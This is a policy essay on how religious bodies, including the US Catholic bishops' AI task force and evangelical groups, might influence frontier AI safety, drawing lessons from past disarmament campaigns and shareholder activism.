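The long life of religious institutions is only partly an advantage with a technology that changes within months. Cantú told his fellow bishops in November 2026 that *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical on workers, had led to minimum wage laws, social security and restrictions on child labour, according to Angelus News' *Young adults, AI, migrants, racial justice and updated pro-life plan*. The US Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935 and a national minimum wage in 1938. The encyclical may have prepared some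 Catholics to support those laws, but the Depression, the unions and Franklin Roosevelt surely mattered more. Even if the encyclical deserved all the credit, 44 years is too long to wait for anyone worried about AI research automating itself. Long life is more helpful once a rule exists, because a church can keep asking whether governments are obeying it after they lose interest.

### What religious groups contributed to earlier disarmament campaigns

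Religious groups took part in campaigns that produced three treaties against weapons. Their actions are much better documented than their effect.

Six non-religious organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Religious groups joined soon afterwards and were valuable partly because they already worked where the mines were. In Cambodia, the Jesuit Refugee Service helped people injured by mines. Tun Channareth, who had lost both legs to a mine and worked with the service, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on the campaign's behalf in 1997, the year governments signed the treaty banning landmines. Diplomats found it hard to defend the weapons in front of survivors. Loss of control over AI has not happened yet, so campaigners against it have no victims who can speak to diplomats.

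The Holy See's contribution to the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions is documented in the diplomatic record. After talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons stalled, Norway began separate negotiations with a small core group of states that included the Holy See. This is the clearest case of a religious body helping to make a disarmament treaty, but an interfaith forum cannot take part in negotiations between states as the Holy See can.

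The World Council of Churches and Soka Gakkai International both campaigned for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017. In the preamble, those states recognised the efforts of "religious leaders", along with scientists, campaigners and survivors of the atomic bombings. An official acknowledgement is better evidence than a campaigner's own account, but it does not show that religious leaders wrote any of the treaty or persuaded any government. Stronger evidence would be, for example, a foreign minister's papers recording that a bishop's visit had changed the country's vote.

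The United States, Russia and China stayed out of all three treaties. A landmine ban can still protect a Cambodian farmer, because Cambodia can clear its own fields. But an agreement on frontier AI that excluded the United States and China would leave out most of the leading developers. Countries can also leave a treaty after joining. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would withdraw from the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

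The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is a closer model for slowing AI, but it did not achieve its aim. Campaigners wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying new nuclear weapons together, with verification. Many churches supported them. In May 1983 the US Catholic bishops approved a pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, by 238 votes to 9. The bishops restored its call to "halt" new weapons, which a late draft had weakened to "curb". The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution the same week.

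The Senate rejected the freeze, and the United States began deploying new missiles in Europe that November. President Reagan had argued that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages, and opponents of an AI slowdown now make a similar argument about China. Public pressure may have helped push Reagan towards the 1987 treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, though historians disagree. The campaign shows that religious leaders can agree on a precise and controversial demand for a slowdown. It also shows that they can have wide public support and still fail to persuade a government that believes it is in a race.

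### Technical knowledge, independence and political division

Some religious leaders admit they know little about AI. In a September 2026 interview with Christian, Cantú said that "everything I know about AI I've learned in the past five months". AP reported that in a later video about what bishops know of technology, he said "we don't know much" but added that they were learning quickly.

Religious leaders can assess AI safety without technical training if they hear experts from both sides, as a judge does when ruling on why a bridge collapsed. The quality of their advice therefore matters more than their own training. The US bishops' closed meeting in September was not reassuring on this point. Some 30 bishops spent two and a half hours with about seven experts, all from four companies, according to The Blaze's *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026), which relays Religion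 News Service. Employees of AI companies know a great deal, but they also have an interest in what bishops conclude.

In Gina Christian's *Experts* (2026), Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist in a Vatican working group, says people should respect the judgement of those closest to the technology. That is sensible when insiders' warnings go against their commercial interest, as their calls for a slower pace did. Their reassurances warrant less deference, and a forum that hears them would also need to hear from outside evaluators.

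Religious leaders' limited independence from government is a harder problem, especially in China. The government requires religious organisations to register, and since 2018 a department of the Communist Party has overseen religious affairs directly. A Chinese religious leader who called for limits on the country's AI companies would probably be repeating the government's view or taking a serious personal risk. A joint statement with American clergy would therefore be poor evidence that Chinese believers wanted those limits.

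For private contact, dependence on the state can be an advantage, because a messenger needs access to the government. Pugwash, the scientists' organisation, is the usual model. The Soviet scientists who attended its meetings during the Cold War were not independent of their government, but they understood American arguments about nuclear testing and could take them home to policymakers. An official of a Chinese Buddhist association might have similar access but is unlikely to understand how developers test a model, so Chinese AI scientists would usually be better messengers. A religious host may be most useful in giving those scientists and their American counterparts a quiet place to meet if official talks break down.

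Political division limits what religious leaders can do in the United States. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in", as Christian reports. Many evangelicals support him. The leaders who wrote to him about AI in 2025 praised him lavishly, but Perrigo noted that their vision differed from his policy and that several of his advisers dismissed the risk of AI escaping human control. Those leaders could probably get a hearing more easily than his opponents, but they would have to be willing to disagree with him.

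The US bishops seem united by comparison. They approved their AI task force unanimously in committee, and none voted against their new rules on investing in AI. Some of this unity comes from asking for things few people oppose, such as protecting children. But in 1983 only nine bishops voted against a letter that challenged a popular president's nuclear policy, so agreement on a specific demand is possible. If the National Council of Churches and the National Association of Evangelicals both asked for outside testing of frontier models, the request would be harder to dismiss as partisan, because their members often disagree about politics.

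The companies may gain more from these conversations than the religious leaders. A photograph with a bishop suggests that an AI company takes ethics seriously, whether or not anything changes. Cantú thinks technologists come to the Catholic Church because it is global and has "nothing to gain from AI". That is nearly true, though a bishops' conference that owns technology shares does have something to gain. The Vatican, at least, appears able to refuse a company. Mint mentions a New York Times report that Anthropic lobbied the Vatican, without success, to change its views on whether AI could be conscious.

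Religious leaders could reduce the risk that their involvement improves a company's reputation undeservedly by publishing what they asked for, what the company answered and who paid for the meeting. Confidential meetings make this harder. The Chatham House Rule lets engineers speak frankly about their fears, but it also lets a company claim that it listened without anyone being able to check whether it agreed to anything. A forum could keep the discussion private and publish its requests afterwards.

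### Levers beyond declarations

Religious organisations lobby, invest and buy things as well as issuing statements, which critics call only words because religious leaders cannot fine a company. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops has used both lobbying and investment to address AI. In 2025 it asked congressional leaders for human oversight of weapons systems and employment decisions, among other things, according to The Blaze. In 2026 it set up a task force and revised its investment rules.

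The conference announced its Task Force on Preserving Human Dignity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence on 16 September in response to Pope Leo's appeal to "build forms of cooperation", according to USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). After meeting the technology experts that day, more than a dozen bishops went to Congress to ask for safety guardrails and laws protecting children online, Angelus News' *USCCB creates AI task force, citing Pope Leo's urgent warning* reports. Cantú, who chairs the task force, wants it to keep talking to AI companies, lobby legislators and teach bishops how the technology works. In The Pillar's *‘We operate with principles’*, he lists the "low hanging fruit" for legislation: children's safety, families, privacy, deepfakes and the banking system.

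These aims do not mention superintelligence, loss of control or limits on training. Neither do the headings of the conference's ten steps for keeping AI at the service of humanity, as listed by USCCB. The closest step is ensuring that people are responsible for decisions, which is human control in the sense of accountability. By November the task force was seeking guardrails on the "development and use" of AI. "Development" could cover frontier training, so the mandate counts as general wording on loss of control.

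The omission isn't due to ignorance. In his November update, Cantú acknowledged fears, even among the bishops, that AI poses an existential threat to humanity, according to Angelus News. He responded by calling the moment a "significant opportunity for the Church". A bishop who shares those fears might reasonably have expected the task force to ask Congress to address them.

The U.S. bishops' revised investment guidelines go further than a statement because the bishops' conference applies them to its own money. Dioceses and other Catholic organisations may also adopt them. The Pillar's *How USCCB will weigh ethical investment in the age of AI* explains that bishops also promise to follow the guidelines when managing Church resources, as a moral commitment rather than binding law. The Dialog's *U.S. bishops update investment guidelines to address AI, cryptocurrency, private prisons* reports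 that the bishops approved them on 18 November by 217 votes to none, with one abstention. The previous version passed by 216 to 10, with five abstentions, according to USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Approve Updated Socially Responsible Investment Guidelines*.

Under the new rules, the conference will not invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". The bishops will also use their shareholder votes to press companies on AI, for example to protect children from exploitation and support workers who lose their jobs to automation.

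The AI exclusion is much vaguer than the one for nuclear weapons. The conference refuses to invest in any company that derives "any revenue" from producing nuclear weapons, which an accountant can check. The AI exclusion depends on a judgement about dignity, so one fund manager might exclude only the makers of sexual deepfakes, while another might exclude every frontier developer because an uncontrolled AI system could kill people. The quoted rule is therefore too vague to count as addressing frontier risk, as was the Rome Call's wish for AI to serve "the good of humanity". The bishops could fix this by adding, for instance, that they will not invest in a developer that automates its AI research without letting outsiders test the means of halting that research.

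Selling shares in an AI company would affect it mostly through publicity, since other investors would buy the shares and the company would lose little money. Shareholder votes, by contrast, force a company's directors to answer a question in public. In 1971 the Episcopal Church asked General Motors' shareholders to vote for leaving South Africa, where the government enforced apartheid. Barely 1 percent of the votes supported the proposal, but churches kept raising the issue, and General Motors announced in 1986 that it would leave. By then it also faced boycotts, sanctions and falling profits. The method can work, but it took 15 years in this case, and churches can use it only at companies whose shares they can buy.

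Catholic hospitals might have quicker influence through their purchasing. They treat more than one in seven US patients each day, according to a Catholic Health Association figure cited by AP. If hospital systems bought AI only from developers that allowed independent testing of their frontier models, developers would have a commercial reason to allow it. The task force has not proposed this. One of its academic consultants, the bioethicist Charles Camosy, told AP that his main concern is keeping people at the centre of healthcare, which is about how hospitals use AI once they have it.

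The National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026. Mint mentions the statement in one sentence without describing its contents, so this coverage doesn't show whether the association takes a position on frontier risk. The association has addressed catastrophic risk before, as its own list of past statements includes *Reduce the Threat of Nuclear Catastrophe* from 2016.

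The National Association of Evangelicals' earlier lobbying may have mattered more for frontier AI than its declarations. In 2025 it urged congressional leaders to oppose a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The association reports that the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. The moratorium could have blocked a law California passed that September, which requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The association said it wanted states to be able to write responsive AI policies, and the rest of its agenda concerned explicit images, children and chatbots, so it probably helped frontier safety without intending to. Its help wasn't decisive, given the margin of the vote and the opposition from many governors and state attorneys general.

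### Results that would show a forum had worked

If a religious forum influenced a treaty, a demand should appear first in an interfaith text and later in the treaty, with a record of how it got there, such as a delegation that proposed the clause and named its source. The preamble to the nuclear ban doesn't meet this standard because states thanked religious leaders only in general terms. Religious groups will have a good opportunity to show such influence at the next conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Negotiators at the 2026 conference removed all the language on AI from their draft, according to the Arms Control Association, and then failed to agree on a final document. If religious groups proposed a sentence on keeping AI from shortening a leader's time to decide, found a state to sponsor it and saw it kept in an agreed text, they could fairly claim some of the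 credit.

A company's commitment would be evidence of a religious forum's influence if the company had not already planned it. Anthropic's call for a slowdown within two weeks of Pope Leo's encyclical would not count, because the company had its own reasons. A stronger case would begin with a dated public request from a forum, for example that a developer let outside evaluators try to halt an automated research system before using it to design another model. The developer would then adopt that condition, name the forum as a reason, and keep to it when a rival moved ahead. If competitors that had no contact with the forum made the same promise at the same time, a new law or a frightening incident would be a more likely explanation.

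A position shared by religious bodies in rival states would be the most valuable result and the hardest to interpret. American and Chinese bodies could easily agree that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, because Joe Biden and Xi Jinping already said so in 2024. To be informative, a joint position would have to go beyond what both governments have accepted, perhaps with a request that each let the other's experts observe a test of whether a frontier model can be shut down. A Chinese religious body is unlikely to sign such a request without official permission, so American officials could infer from its signature that Beijing was at least willing to have the idea discussed.
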